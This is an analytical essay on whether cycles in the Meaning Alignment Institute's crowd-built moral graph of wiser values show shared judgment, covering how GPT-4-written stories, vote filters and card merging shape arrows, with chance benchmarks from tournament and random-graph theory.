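# Cycles and intransitivity in crowd-built graphs of wiser values

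## What is a graph of value upgrades, and what has been reported about its cycles?

A moral graph is a map of values that many people draw together. Each point is a value, and an arrow runs from one value to another where people agree that someone who moved from the first to the second became wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, proposed the idea in 2023 as a way to decide which values an AI chatbot should follow when it answers a difficult question. Following the arrows from an ordinary value is meant to lead to wiser ones, but this fails wherever the arrows form a cycle, a chain that leads back to its starting value.

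Three values are enough to form a cycle. For example, someone advising a person in distress might value frank counsel, patient listening, or helping the person act independently. Raters might agree that an adviser who moved from frank counsel to patient listening became wiser, having learned that people take in hard facts only once they feel heard. They might also see wisdom in moving from listening to fostering independence, since a person who feels heard may still be stuck, and in moving from independence back to frank counsel, since nobody acts well without the facts. Each move seems like a lesson learned, but an adviser who made all three would be back at frank counsel.

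None of the three values can then count as the wisest, because for each one the raters have endorsed another as wiser. Deleting one arrow would restore an order, but the top value depends on which arrow is deleted. Independence comes out on top without the arrow from independence to frank counsel, and listening does without the arrow from listening to independence. The cycle affects only the ranking among these three, so a fourth value that the raters thought wiser than all of them could still rank above them.

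One might expect hundreds of people voting on contentious questions to produce many cycles. If a graph has almost none, its voters may share a sense of which values are wiser, or the procedure that built the graph may have left little chance for cycles to form.

### From an interview to an arrow

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the fullest account of the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, and they tried it out with 500 Americans. They consider words such as "freedom" and "honesty" too vague to compare, so they define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when choosing, and that matter to the person as more than a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that the place is open, and will also want it to allow an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy counts as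 a value here, because only that connects the choice to something the person cherishes.

A values card is a short written statement of one such value, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of the things its holder pays attention to. Honesty takes several cards, because one honest person pays attention to how strong the evidence is, another to how a listener might misread the words, and a third to whether the words feel true in the body when spoken.

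Participants create their cards in an interview with a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. One participant first answered a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion this way: "Don't do it. Life is sacred to God." The chatbot asked what had guided the participant through hard decisions in the past, and after several exchanges proposed a card titled "Religious Adherence". The card's list includes situations where a person's beliefs guide decisions, and actions that fit those beliefs. The participant accepted the card, but only for conversations with fellow Christians. In the trial, 97% of participants reached a card. The software also looked for earlier cards that described the same value, so that people who attend to the same things share one point in the graph.

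That participant's reservation about other faiths shows why an arrow needs a context, the kind of situation for which people judge it. A language model drafted the trial's contexts from the questions, and one of them is "When advising someone in distress". An upgrade is an arrow from a less wise value to a wiser one in a stated context, so a complete record of it includes two cards and a context.

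Upgrades come from votes on short stories. GPT-4 writes about an imaginary person who used to live by one card and now lives by another, and explains what the person learned. In one story from the trial, the narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". Discipline was meant to bring a sense of achievement and personal growth, and the narrator learns that curiosity is a better way to reach both. Each participant reads three such stories and answers "yes", "no", or "not sure" to whether the person became wiser, without having to say which card they prefer. "Wiser" here means roughly that the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it against other concerns. If enough participants agree that the person became wiser, the graph gains an arrow between the two cards.

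### Cycles, gaps and unranked pairs

A graph without any cycle is acyclic. Its values can be listed in a single column with every arrow pointing up. There may be many such orderings. For example, if arrows run from discipline to both curiosity and patience, then curiosity and patience can go in either order. An acyclic graph also has at least one value with no arrow leading out of it, because a path that follows the arrows can never return to a value it has passed, and the graph has a finite number of values, so the path must end. Paths from different starting points may end at different values, so an acyclic graph need not have a single wisest value.

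The relation "wiser than" is transitive if, whenever B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, C is also wiser than A. If no value is wiser than itself, a transitive relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, each pointing to the wiser value. By transitivity, the first two arrows make C wiser than A. The third makes A wiser than C, so A would have to be wiser than itself. A genuine cycle would therefore show that "wiser than", as people apply it, is not transitive. But transitivity can also fail without a cycle, as when B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, but A and C are on a par.

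A missing arrow between two values doesn't show which one voters would find wiser. Suppose voters have endorsed the moves from A to B and from B to C, but nobody has voted on A and C. If asked, voters might find C wiser, disagree, or find A wiser, which would create a cycle. Most pairs in the trial graph have no arrow. Its 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and its 100 arrows can join at most 100 of them, less than 3%.

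PageRank, the algorithm that picks the winning values, fills some of these gaps by counting votes indirectly. A vote for B over A also counts towards C if C was voted wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a degree of transitivity, which they think holds for at least one step but needs more research. To support the assumption, they cite a survey in which they showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Participants were approving a placement they could already see. Their answers are some evidence that B belongs between A and C, but the question did not ask anyone to compare A with C directly.

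A pair can also stay unranked after people have thought about it. In the trial's parenting question, participants agreed that curiosity was an upgrade from discipline, but they judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment better than the other. Moving between those two means turning to a different good, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a "shift in focus" and do not count as a gain in wisdom. A drawing of the graph shows no arrow between such a pair, just as it shows none between a pair that was never voted on. In a cycle, by contrast, voters have endorsed every arrow, but no single ranking can fit them all.

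Cycles also differ in whose judgments they contain. If a single rater endorses all three moves in the example about distress, that rater's judgments are circular, and the rater may want to reconsider them. The trial was very unlikely to detect this because each person had only three stories, the minimum needed for a cycle of three values, and all three would have had to connect the same three cards.

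When a group makes the judgments, different people may support different arrows. One set of voters may support the move to listening, a second the move to independence, and a third the move back to frank counsel, without any one person endorsing all three. A cycle in the group's graph therefore doesn't prove that any individual's judgments contradict each other, even when every arrow belongs to the same context.

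Pooling arrows from several contexts can create a cycle even when the judgments behind them are consistent. For example, listening may be wiser than frank counsel for a friend in distress, while frank counsel may be wiser than listening for a friend about to sign a bad contract. If the graph leaves out these contexts, one arrow runs from frank counsel to listening and another runs back. A count of cycles is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows whether the people counting kept the contexts separate.

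### One small cycle, two contested arrows

For their trial, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online research panel, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, all of them meant to divide people:

- the Christian girl's question about abortion;
- a parent's question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework and spends all his time at the computer;
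- a request to describe the weapons that the rioters of January 6 used, meaning the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

The median participant finished in 15 minutes. Out of all this came a graph with 85 distinct values and 100 arrows.

The paper discusses cycles only in part of one sentence and a footnote. It reports that the sample built a coherent graph with "only one small cycle", and that the aggregation ignored that cycle's arrows. It does not give the cycle's length, the values on it, the question it arose from, or whether its arrows shared a context. The paper separately mentions conflicts between values that no third value could balance, and puts their frequency at about 4%. The graph leaves these conflicts out, so it makes no recommendation about them.

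One cycle in 100 arrows is little evidence that a graph about abortion and the Capitol riot is orderly unless we know how many cycles the same arrows would have formed if their directions had been arbitrary. The paper does not include this comparison.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial from October 2023, gives different numbers. (DFT stands for "democratic fine-tuning", the institute's name for training a model on values gathered this way.) It counts 71 potential arrows with enough votes to consider, 2 of which the institute dropped because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. The report's list of limitations adds that the institute makes no arrow where people disagree about direction, or where there "would be loops in the graph".

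The two accounts count different things. A contested arrow is a dispute over one pair of values, whereas a cycle of three or more values can consist entirely of arrows that nobody disputes. "Two out of 71" is therefore not a rate of cycles, and "one small cycle" does not measure how often people disagreed. The two counts overlap only if a contested pair is drawn with both its arrows, which makes a loop of two values. The 2024 paper's single small cycle might conceivably be such a loop, but neither account confirms this.

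The totals are also hard to reconcile, since taking 2 from 71 leaves 69 arrows and the paper reports 100. The later count may treat the same pair in two contexts as two arrows. It may also use a looser rule, since the paper describes an arrow as the view of a majority and the earlier report describes a stricter screen. The treatment of loops differs too. If the institute declined to make any arrow that would close a loop, the finished graph could not have contained a cycle. The cycle in the paper would then have to come from the data before that cleaning, or from a graph built under another rule. The low count of cycles cannot show whether voters agreed if the graph is acyclic because its makers removed the loops.

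More data would help, and in October 2023 the institute planned a graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world, estimating $50,000 for recruitment and computing. The 2024 paper mentions a "new, larger moral graph" on which training was under way. The work that followed, however, relied on machine-written material. An undated project page, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as work in progress and a proposal to apply moral graphs to San Francisco's housing policy debates as unfunded. Klingefjord's grant proposal, in *Wise AI*, describes generating synthetic data from the same theories of moral learning and using crowd workers to evaluate the resulting model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2024 model, *WiseLLama-8B*, was trained on synthetic conversations about values, and its documentation has no figures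 on cycles.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still relied on the trial with 500 Americans and listed as an open question whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. No title in the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which runs to February 2026, announces a larger crowd-built graph. The public evidence on cycles in such graphs therefore comes from one graph. Counting cycles in a synthetic graph would be a poor substitute, because it would measure how consistently a language model ranks values rather than how consistently people do.

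### A shared gradient or a struggle for power

The Meaning Alignment Institute had decided how to interpret cycles before it had any data. In its August 2023 *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord imagine three participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Edelman and Klingefjord suggest that it might be reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too, since Alice has in effect called Betty wise on this subject and Betty points to Carla. This seems to them "especially fair" if the graph is acyclic. In that case, people do not contest which values are more comprehensive, and the graph has a clear "wisdom gradient" on which they roughly agree even though they vote for different values.

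People who hold different values can still agree about which values are wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports instances from the trial in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values but both judged a third to be wiser than either. A plain vote would have recorded only their disagreement. Edelman and Klingefjord also propose an adjustable setting for how far a model should move toward the values judged wiser. A cautious setting would keep the model close to the values people themselves voted for, while a bolder one would have it act on values wiser than most users would have chosen, as long as those values still seemed grounded in the users' own contributions.

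A shared gradient should make cycles rare, but finding few cycles is not enough to show that people share one. Alice has endorsed the step from her own value to Betty's, but she has said nothing about Carla's and might reject it. The chain from Alice's value through Betty's to Carla's would still be acyclic, because a cycle needs an arrow that leads back, and nobody has compared the two ends.

Edelman and Klingefjord interpret cycles as a sign of conflict over power. They write that democracy is sometimes a search for an outcome that serves everyone and sometimes a way to decide who wins and who loses. They designed their process for the first case and tried to filter out the second. The interview asks for the personal values behind a group's goals. A later screen asks which values are wise to consider, without mentioning whose interests they serve. The comparison of values also assumes that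 some balance between them exists. If a dispute is really about "hard power", meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses, they expect participants to get past these filters and claim that their own group's value is the more comprehensive one. This should produce cycles, because "Group A's answers will point one way; group B's, the other."

In 2023 they proposed a drastic remedy. They would "aggressively" unwind the arrows around a cycle and erase the related votes, so that the process would fail visibly and another mechanism, better suited to negotiation between opponents, could take over. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues still expected questions without any balancing value to appear as cycles, and conceded that their process has no answer to them. They suggested milder remedies, either separate personalised models or a vote.

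The diagnosis is incomplete, because two opposed groups do not by themselves produce a cycle of three values. Suppose each group has its own consistent ranking, one group is larger, and everybody votes on every pair. The larger group then wins every pair on which the two differ, so the arrows reproduce its ranking, which has no cycles. The graph shows no sign of the conflict. This is a problem for a warning signal, because Edelman and Klingefjord say the process should resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities." A stricter rule that discards arrows with divided votes would protect the minority better, but it would leave those pairs unconnected and still produce no cycle.

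A change in what an arrow represents may be part of the explanation. In the 2023 introduction, each vote is a separate arrow, so two groups that vote in opposite directions on a pair of values create a loop between those values, as the authors predicted. When an arrow instead represents agreement among many voters, the same conflict appears as a split vote. In the trial, any such conflict would be among the 2 contested arrows out of 71. A conflict between two groups could still produce a longer cycle if different people vote on different pairs, as they did in the trial, and each group happens to dominate some of the pairs. That cycle would be due as much to chance in who saw which story as to the conflict.

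A cycle also doesn't have to involve power. The raters in the example about distress had no interests to protect, and each of their three judgments was sincere. The trial's data might show whether its one cycle was of this kind. The institute published an export of the graph, along with data on the participants. If the export still contains the cycle's arrows, someone could check whether the people who voted on them divided by party.

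## Could a cycle have survived the way the graph was built?

A cycle of three values can appear in a moral graph only if a language model proposes all three arrows, enough raters endorse each one, and nobody deletes any of them afterwards. In the trial with 500 Americans, a cycle could fail at any of these steps, whatever the participants thought about wisdom.

### How GPT-4 chose what people voted on

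In the method Klingefjord and colleagues describe, one prompt has GPT-4 group values cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and another has it pick a pair. The model then answers a fixed series of questions about what both values were really about, what the imaginary person came to understand about the first value, and how each item on the first card changed as a result. It turns these answers into the story that participants read.

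People can vote only on the pairs this selection produces, and grouping similar cards makes some cycles much less likely to appear than others. Suppose each value in a long chain is a small improvement on the one before, but raters would find the first value wiser than the last. The arrow that closes this cycle would join the two least similar cards, which the model is unlikely to group together. Without that arrow, the graph would show a chain and no cycle.

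The questions also presuppose a direction, because asking what became clear about the first value assumes that something did. For the move from discipline to curiosity, GPT-4 wrote about a narrator who pushed through routines and felt exhausted. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spent hours reading about it without having to force it. The opposite story would be just as easy to write. Its narrator might chase every new interest, finish nothing, and discover that a daily routine turns an interest into a skill. Many raters might say yes to either story if they saw it alone. Their answers would form a cycle of two values, but only if GPT-4 wrote both stories.

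The astronomy story is also awkward to reject because its narrator speaks in the first person and already regards the change as progress. A rater who answers "no" has to disagree with someone about that person's own life. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to suggest a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that real accounts of changed values, taken from users' chats, might one day replace the invented ones.

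The Meaning Alignment Institute raised a similar concern about more capable systems. Its 2023 report suggests that a superintelligent AI could add arrows to a moral graph for humans to check, but only if the AI cannot produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary moves. The institute reports no test of whether GPT-4 could already produce such reasoning.

GPT-4 also influenced the cards, since it interviewed the participants and drafted the cards they approved. In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute warned that such a chatbot might "lead the witness" and give people cards that do not represent their true position. A language model also wrote the contexts. If it described them too narrowly, the three arrows of a cycle may have ended up under three different labels, and a count that treats each context separately would miss the cycle.

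### Three stories per person

Each participant judged three stories, so 500 people gave at most 1,500 answers. The institute considered 71 potential arrows that had enough votes, an average of at most about 21 answers each. The software chose the stories whose subject was closest to the participant's own card.

Sorting by closeness concentrates votes on neighbouring values, which helps three similar cards collect the votes needed for a cycle. It also tends to give people with different values different arrows to judge. For example, people who favour frank counsel may vote mostly on moves away from frankness, and people who favour independence mostly on moves away from independence. If each group admires what it lacks, the graph may contain a cycle that would disappear if everyone voted on all three pairs. The original design would have divided the voting further, because it asked participants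 only whether another value was more comprehensive than the one they had put forward.

### What the filters removed

The two accounts of the trial differ on how the answers became arrows.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Wiser, less wise, unrelated or parallel concern, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Condition for an arrow | Few raters see the opposite direction, and the answers are not too scattered | A majority agrees |
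| Loops | No arrow where there "would be loops in the graph" | One cycle found, and its arrows ignored in the aggregation |

The answer options matter because "no" is ambiguous. A rater who answers "no" may think the person in the story became less wise, which supports an arrow in the opposite direction, or merely turned to a different concern, which supports no arrow. Raters with four options could express either view. With only three, the votes could support a reverse arrow only if GPT-4 had also written a story in that direction.

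The 2023 report describes two filters. One discards an arrow if a "substantial minority" thinks it should point the other way. The other discards an arrow if the answers have high entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the options. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the options, where *p* is the share of answers an option receives. With four options, it is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when the answers are split equally.

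Suppose 20 people rate a story. If 17 see a gain in wisdom and each of the other options gets one vote, the entropy is 0.85. If 10 see a gain, 2 see a loss, 4 see a parallel concern and 4 are unsure, it rises to 1.76. A strict filter would discard this arrow even though the raters who saw a gain outnumber those who saw a loss five to one. An even split between gain and loss has an entropy of 1, so the same filter might keep it, and only the test for a substantial minority would remove it. A majority rule is looser and would keep an arrow that 11 of the 20 endorse, even if the other 9 think the person became less wise.

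The two filters can break cycles but can't create them, because they only remove arrows. They are especially likely to remove the arrows that cycles depend on, because raters tend to divide over values they find about equally wise, and the arrow between two such values could easily have pointed the other way. A high enough threshold can even make some group cycles impossible.

The institute reports that it dropped 2 arrows because of their direction, but not how many it dropped because the answers were scattered, or what cut-offs it used. It says it looks for "three things" before it draws an arrow, but describes only two. The third might be the check for loops, which comes up later in the report. The institute refers readers to its code for details. OpenAI (2023), which funded the trial, maintains a public repository of code from the ten teams in its grant programme, so other researchers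 can examine how the filters worked.

The rule against loops is much stronger than either filter because it keeps the graph acyclic however people vote. If the software applies the rule as the arrows come in, their order can also determine which value ranks highest. Suppose raters endorse all three moves in the example about advising someone in distress. The software rejects whichever arrow comes last, so the value at the start of that arrow ranks highest. GPT-4 kept generating stories in the background, so the result could depend only on the order in which it wrote them.

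The 2024 paper reports a cycle, so the institute may instead have drawn all the arrows first and looked for cycles afterwards. The count of one cycle would then be genuine, but the graph might already have been missing its contested and scattered arrows. Neither account gives the order of these steps.

### Raters who always say yes

In an extreme case, a graph could be free of cycles without any contribution from the crowd. Suppose GPT-4 proposes only moves up a ranking of its own, and raters say yes to every story. Every arrow then follows GPT-4's ranking from a lower-ranked value to a higher one, so no path of arrows can return to the value where it started.

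In the example about distress, the model might rank frank counsel lowest, listening above it and independence highest. It would then write one story about an adviser who learns to listen and another about an adviser who learns to foster independence, but none about an adviser who moves from independence back to frank counsel. Participants would never vote on that move, so the graph would contain no cycle even if all of them would have endorsed it.

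More careful raters would not change this. If they rejected half the stories, the remaining arrows would still point up the same ranking. Their rejections would affect which values are connected, and perhaps which come out on top, but could not produce a cycle, so we could learn nothing about the raters from the absence of cycles. The four-option version could be an exception only if enough "less wise" answers created an arrow in the opposite direction.

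Even without an explicit ranking, the model might tend to present the gentler or more open-ended approach as the later lesson. Every cycle needs at least one arrow that goes against this tendency, so cycles would be rare. Several upgrades in the institute's report are consistent with it. Participants endorsed the move from discipline to curiosity, and agreed that it is wiser to help confused people engage with their confusion than to have them follow their intuition. They also preferred helping people find mentors or explore their options to giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and thought it better still to help them think critically about those viewpoints. A chatbot could plausibly have produced this order without any participants, but many people would produce it too, so the examples do not show whether the order came from the model or the participants.

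### Signs that the raters made a difference

The trial probably did not match the extreme case exactly, because Klingefjord and colleagues found a cycle. There should have been none if every proposal had gone up a single ranking and only endorsements had created arrows.

The two contested arrows also count against it. The institute calls them "bidirectional", so people must have been able to support either direction for those pairs. GPT-4 may have written a story for each direction, which would mean its proposals did not follow a single ranking. Or raters who read one story may have answered that the person had become less wise, which would mean they were not saying yes to everything.

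Participants could also reject a story, as they seem to have done when they ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other. But neither account gives the share of "yes" answers. If it was 95%, the participants were close to the raters in the extreme case, but if it was 60%, they rejected many of the model's proposals and the graph depends more on their judgment.

The small number of contested arrows is harder to interpret. It suggests that the institute did not get an orderly graph by discarding many disputed arrows. Two deletions are unlikely to have broken many cycles when so few pairs had an arrow to begin with. But raters who agree with whatever story they read would also produce few disputes. To tell shared judgment from persuasion, researchers would have to show other raters the opposite story and see whether they reject it.

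### How merging cards can create or hide a cycle

The trial's one cycle is weaker evidence because it could have come from the software that merges cards rather than from the raters. Before showing a participant a new card, the software looks for existing cards with similar lists of things to attend to, ignoring titles. A language model then decides whether any of them describes the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues set strict criteria for a match. People who follow one list must attend to exactly the same things as people who follow the other, and the people who wrote the cards must regard any difference as an oversight.

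If the software finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and rates how well it fits. In a later check, 95% felt their merged card represented them well. About 485 participants reached a card and the graph has 85 values, so the software must have merged many cards, unless the graph leaves out values that no arrow reached.

Merging two cards by mistake can create a cycle. Suppose raters endorse a chain of four cards that runs from frank counsel to patient listening, then to fostering independence, then to well-timed frankness, or telling people hard truths once they are ready to hear them. The chain describes someone who returns to frankness after learning when to use it. If the software merges the two frankness cards, the last arrow leads back to the first card and creates a cycle, although nobody judged plain frank counsel wiser than fostering independence. The criteria should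 keep these cards separate, because only one involves attention to timing, but a language model could overlook the difference.

An error of this kind could produce a cycle even if GPT-4 had followed a consistent ranking and the raters had said yes to everything, so the single cycle is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it first seems.

The opposite mistake, where the software keeps two cards separate even though they state the same value, can hide a cycle. One arrow may lead out from the first copy while another leads back to the second, so the graph shows a chain when the raters' judgments in effect form a cycle. Duplicates also split the votes, so some arrows may not get enough to count.

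Merging too much can hide a cycle as well. If the software treats listening and independence as one value, the cycle in the distress example shrinks to a pair of opposing arrows, one from frank counsel to the merged card and one back. The filter for contested arrows would probably remove this pair. Readers of the results would see a disagreement about two values and would not learn that the raters had endorsed a cycle of three.

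The timing of mergers also matters. In its 2023 design, the institute planned to merge cards in the background throughout the process, so two cards could gather arrows separately before becoming a single point. One way to check a reported cycle would be to restore the original cards and see whether the cycle remains.

### A procedure in which cycles could show

A better test would look for cycles deliberately. Before any voting, the organisers would pick sets of three cards partly at random, so that the model's judgements of what is wiser do not determine which cards are compared. Some sets should include cards that are not close neighbours.

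All the stories about a set should then share one context and stay within it. The astronomy story has the context "When motivation is an issue", and its cards come from the question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework. But the story is about an adult's hobby. A rater could think the narrator became wiser about hobbies and still doubt that curiosity is the better guide for the parent.

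Every pair in a set needs two stories of similar length and quality, one in each direction. If raters accept one story and reject its reverse, they have shown a preference for one direction. If they accept both, the stories themselves may have persuaded them, or the context may be too vague. If they reject both, they probably see the move as a change of focus, with no gain either way.

Each set has three pairs with two stories each, or six stories in total. At 20 answers per story, a set takes 120 answers, so the trial's 1,500 answers would have been enough for 12 complete sets. These would cover far fewer values than the 85 in the trial's graph, but the organisers would know that a cycle could have appeared in every set.

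The same answers could also show whether individuals endorse cycles. If each participant judged all three pairs in one set, with the direction of each story chosen at random, about a quarter of participants would get three stories that form a cycle. Anyone who said yes to all three would have endorsed the whole cycle alone. This would take only three stories per person, the number used in the trial.

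Finally, the organisers would need to publish what they discarded. The record would list every story people voted on, the number of answers of each kind, the reason for dropping any arrow, and the cards the software merged. OpenAI encouraged the teams in its grant programme to document their work in "run reports", and a list of discarded arrows would fit there. Other researchers could then restore those arrows and recount the cycles under looser rules.

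## How many cycles would coin flips have produced?

If coin flips had set the direction of every arrow, the graph would contain no judgments about wisdom, but it might still have very few cycles. The average number of cycles across such graphs is the chance benchmark.

### When every pair has an arrow

Suppose raters have compared all three pairs among three values. Each of the three arrows can point either way, so there are eight possible results. Six of them put the values in a clear order. In the other two, the arrows run in a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise. Coin flips make all eight results equally likely, so a triple is cyclic with probability 1/4. A complete graph of 85 values has 98,770 triples, and coin flips would make about 24,700 of them cyclic.

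In 1940 M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith used cyclic triples, which they called circular triads, to measure how consistent a judge is. Their count depends only on how many comparisons each item wins. In every triple that is not cyclic, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s*−1)/2 triples. Adding these up over all items gives the number of non-cyclic triples, and the rest are cyclic.

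Their own data on a dog choosing between six foods, which R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces, show how this works.

| Food | Chosen over | Wins (*s*) | Triples it tops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | biscuit, chocolate, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Chocolate | biscuit, apple, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Biscuit | apple, pear | 2 | 1 |
| Pear | apple, cheese | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | biscuit, apple | 2 | 1 |
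| Apple | meat | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 15 |

Six foods make 20 triples, so 5 are circular. The coefficient of consistence (often written "consistency") is 1 − *T*/*T*max, where *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*max is the largest number possible. *T*max is *n*(*n*²−4)/24 for an even number of items *n*, or *n*(*n*²−1)/24 for an odd one. A perfectly ordered set of choices scores 1. For six foods *T*max is 8, so the dog scores 1 − 5/8, or 0.375.

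R Documentation labels this "moderate consistency", which overstates it. Coin flips would also make 5 of the 20 triples circular on average, and would make 5 or fewer circular about half the time. A coefficient above zero is therefore not in itself a sign of order. For *n* items, its expected value under coin flips is 3/(*n*+2) if *n* is even and 3/(*n*+1) if *n* is odd, which is 0.375 for 6 items, 0.09 for 30 and 0.03 for 85. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), which uses the coefficient to test classification software, gives the same value for random choices among 30 items, rounded to 0.1.

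The dog was also more orderly than its score suggests. It chose apple over meat, although apple lost to every other food and meat beat every other food. Four of the five circular triads include that choice. Reversing it would leave one circular triad and raise the coefficient to 0.875. A graph can therefore have many more cycles than odd judgments.

Coin flips also come close to producing as many circular triads as possible, since no more than about a quarter of the triples in a large complete graph can be circular. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes another process that reaches this share. Players belong to three equal groups called rock, paper and scissors. Matches within a group are coin flips, but between groups rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper and paper always beats rock. So a count near the benchmark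 could come from raters with no view or from raters with firm circular views. Only repeated votes on the same pairs would distinguish these cases, because coin flips would change from one round to the next.

### When most pairs have no arrow

In a complete graph, looking at triples is enough, because every longer cycle contains a circular triad. Suppose arrows run from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. A complete graph also has an arrow between A and C. A, B and C form a circular triad if that arrow runs from C to A, and A, C and D form one if it runs from A to C. The trial graph has arrows on less than 3% of its pairs, so A and C will usually have none, and the cycle of four can exist without any smaller one. A benchmark for this graph therefore has to count cycles of each length separately.

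Suppose 100 arrows fall at random on the 3,570 pairs that 85 values make. The expected number of cycles of length *k* is the product of three quantities:

- the number of loops of *k* values one could draw, ignoring direction, which is 85 × 84 × … (*k* factors) divided by 2*k*;
- the probability that all *k* pairs on a loop receive an arrow, which is (100 × 99 × …)/(3,570 × 3,569 × …), again with *k* factors above and below;
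- the probability that *k* coin flips send every arrow the same way round, which is 2/2^*k*.

| Length | Possible loops | Loops with an arrow on every pair | Share that run in a circle | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98,770 | 2.11 | 1/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 6,074,355 | 3.53 | 1/8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 393,618,204 | 6.15 | 1/16 | 0.38 |
| All lengths | | | | 3.6 |

A short calculation confirms the first row. Each pair has an arrow with probability 100/3,570, or 0.028. Multiplying the cube of that by the 98,770 possible triples gives about 2.2 triples with all three pairs connected. If coin flips set the arrows' directions, a quarter of those, or 0.54, would be cycles on average.

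If the "small" cycle that Klingefjord and colleagues found had at most five values, coin flips would have produced 1.35 such cycles on average, and the trial produced one. The average for cycles of all lengths, 3.6, is misleading because a few random graphs with many cycles raise it. Cycles can share arrows, as in the dog example, so a graph with one tangled region may contain dozens of them.

The chance of having no cycle at all shows how large this effect is. If cycles occurred independently, an average of 3.6 per graph would leave about 3% of random graphs without one. *The birth of the strong components* (Dovgal, de Panafieu and colleagues, 2020) gives the actual probability for large random graphs in terms of λ, the average number of arrows leading out of each point. When λ is below 1, the probability approaches (1−λ)*e*^(λ+λ²/2) as the graph grows, so a large graph with half as many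 arrows as points has no cycle about 93% of the time. When λ is above 1, the probability shrinks exponentially as the graph grows. The trial graph, with 100 arrows for 85 values, is just past this threshold. The formula for graphs near the threshold gives a probability of about one in seven, compared with 3% if cycles were independent, though it is exact only for very large graphs.

Coin flips would have produced no cycles about one time in seven, so even a trial without cycles would have been modest evidence of order. One small cycle is even weaker evidence, and is not far from what chance would produce.

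The benchmark is also very sensitive to the number of arrows because the graph is so close to the threshold. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 account leaves 69 arrows after its two deletions, whereas the other published total is 100. If 69 arrows fell at random on 85 values, the expected number of cycles of all lengths would drop from 3.6 to 0.4, and most such graphs would have none. One cycle would then be slightly more than expected by chance.

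### Clusters, contexts and a better benchmark

Real arrows are not placed at random, because GPT-4 grouped similar cards before it proposed pairs. Arrows concentrated in small groups complete many more triples, which raises the number of three-card cycles expected from coin flips. Keeping contexts separate lowers that number, because three arrows then count as a cycle only if they all have the same context. The next table shows how much grouping and context can change the benchmark for cycles of three. Its groupings are invented, since neither account of the trial describes how the arrows were spread.

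| Where 100 arrows fall | Fully compared triples | Circular under coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere among 85 values | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| Within three blocks of 28 values, one per question | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Within 17 groups of 5 values | 34 | 8.5 |
| Anywhere, but divided at random among 10 contexts | 0.02 | 0.005 |

If the arrows were packed into groups of five, finding only one small cycle would be a strong sign of order. If they were scattered over ten contexts and the cycle had to stay within one of them, one cycle would be almost 200 times the number expected by chance. None of these figures account for the filters on contested arrows, which also reduce the number of cycles.

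A better benchmark keeps the real arrows in place and chooses each one's direction by coin flip. Biologists do this when they study dominance within animal groups, where the graphs also have gaps because many pairs never fight. Shizuka and McDonald (2015), in *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*, collected data on 172 animal groups from 113 studies. For each group, they kept the record of who had fought whom, chose the winners at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 99% of the groups, the real graph had fewer circular triads than the random ones did on average.

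The same procedure would work for the moral graph. Someone would take the arrows from before any filtering, with their contexts, flip a coin for each one, count the cycles, and repeat. The result would be the share of random graphs with one cycle or fewer, and clustering and contexts would no longer distort it. The procedure would not correct for stories that persuaded raters to endorse whichever direction GPT-4 had written.

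Shizuka and McDonald chose not to make their random graphs preserve each member's number of wins, because a hierarchy consists partly of some members beating many others. Random graphs that preserved how many comparisons each value wins would already contain most of the hierarchy, so the real graph would look unremarkable beside them.

They also counted triples with only two arrows, which are far more common in a sparse graph. A hundred arrows scattered over 85 values make about 230 pairs of arrows that share a value, but only two complete triples. A pair forms a chain if one arrow leads into the shared value and the other leads out. Otherwise, both arrows point towards it or both point away. Coin flips give a chain half the time, or about 115 chains, with a standard deviation of about 8. In a perfectly ordered graph with randomly chosen pairs, the shared value ranks between the other two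 only a third of the time, which gives about 77 chains. Shizuka and McDonald found fewer chains than expected in 89% of the groups that had gaps.

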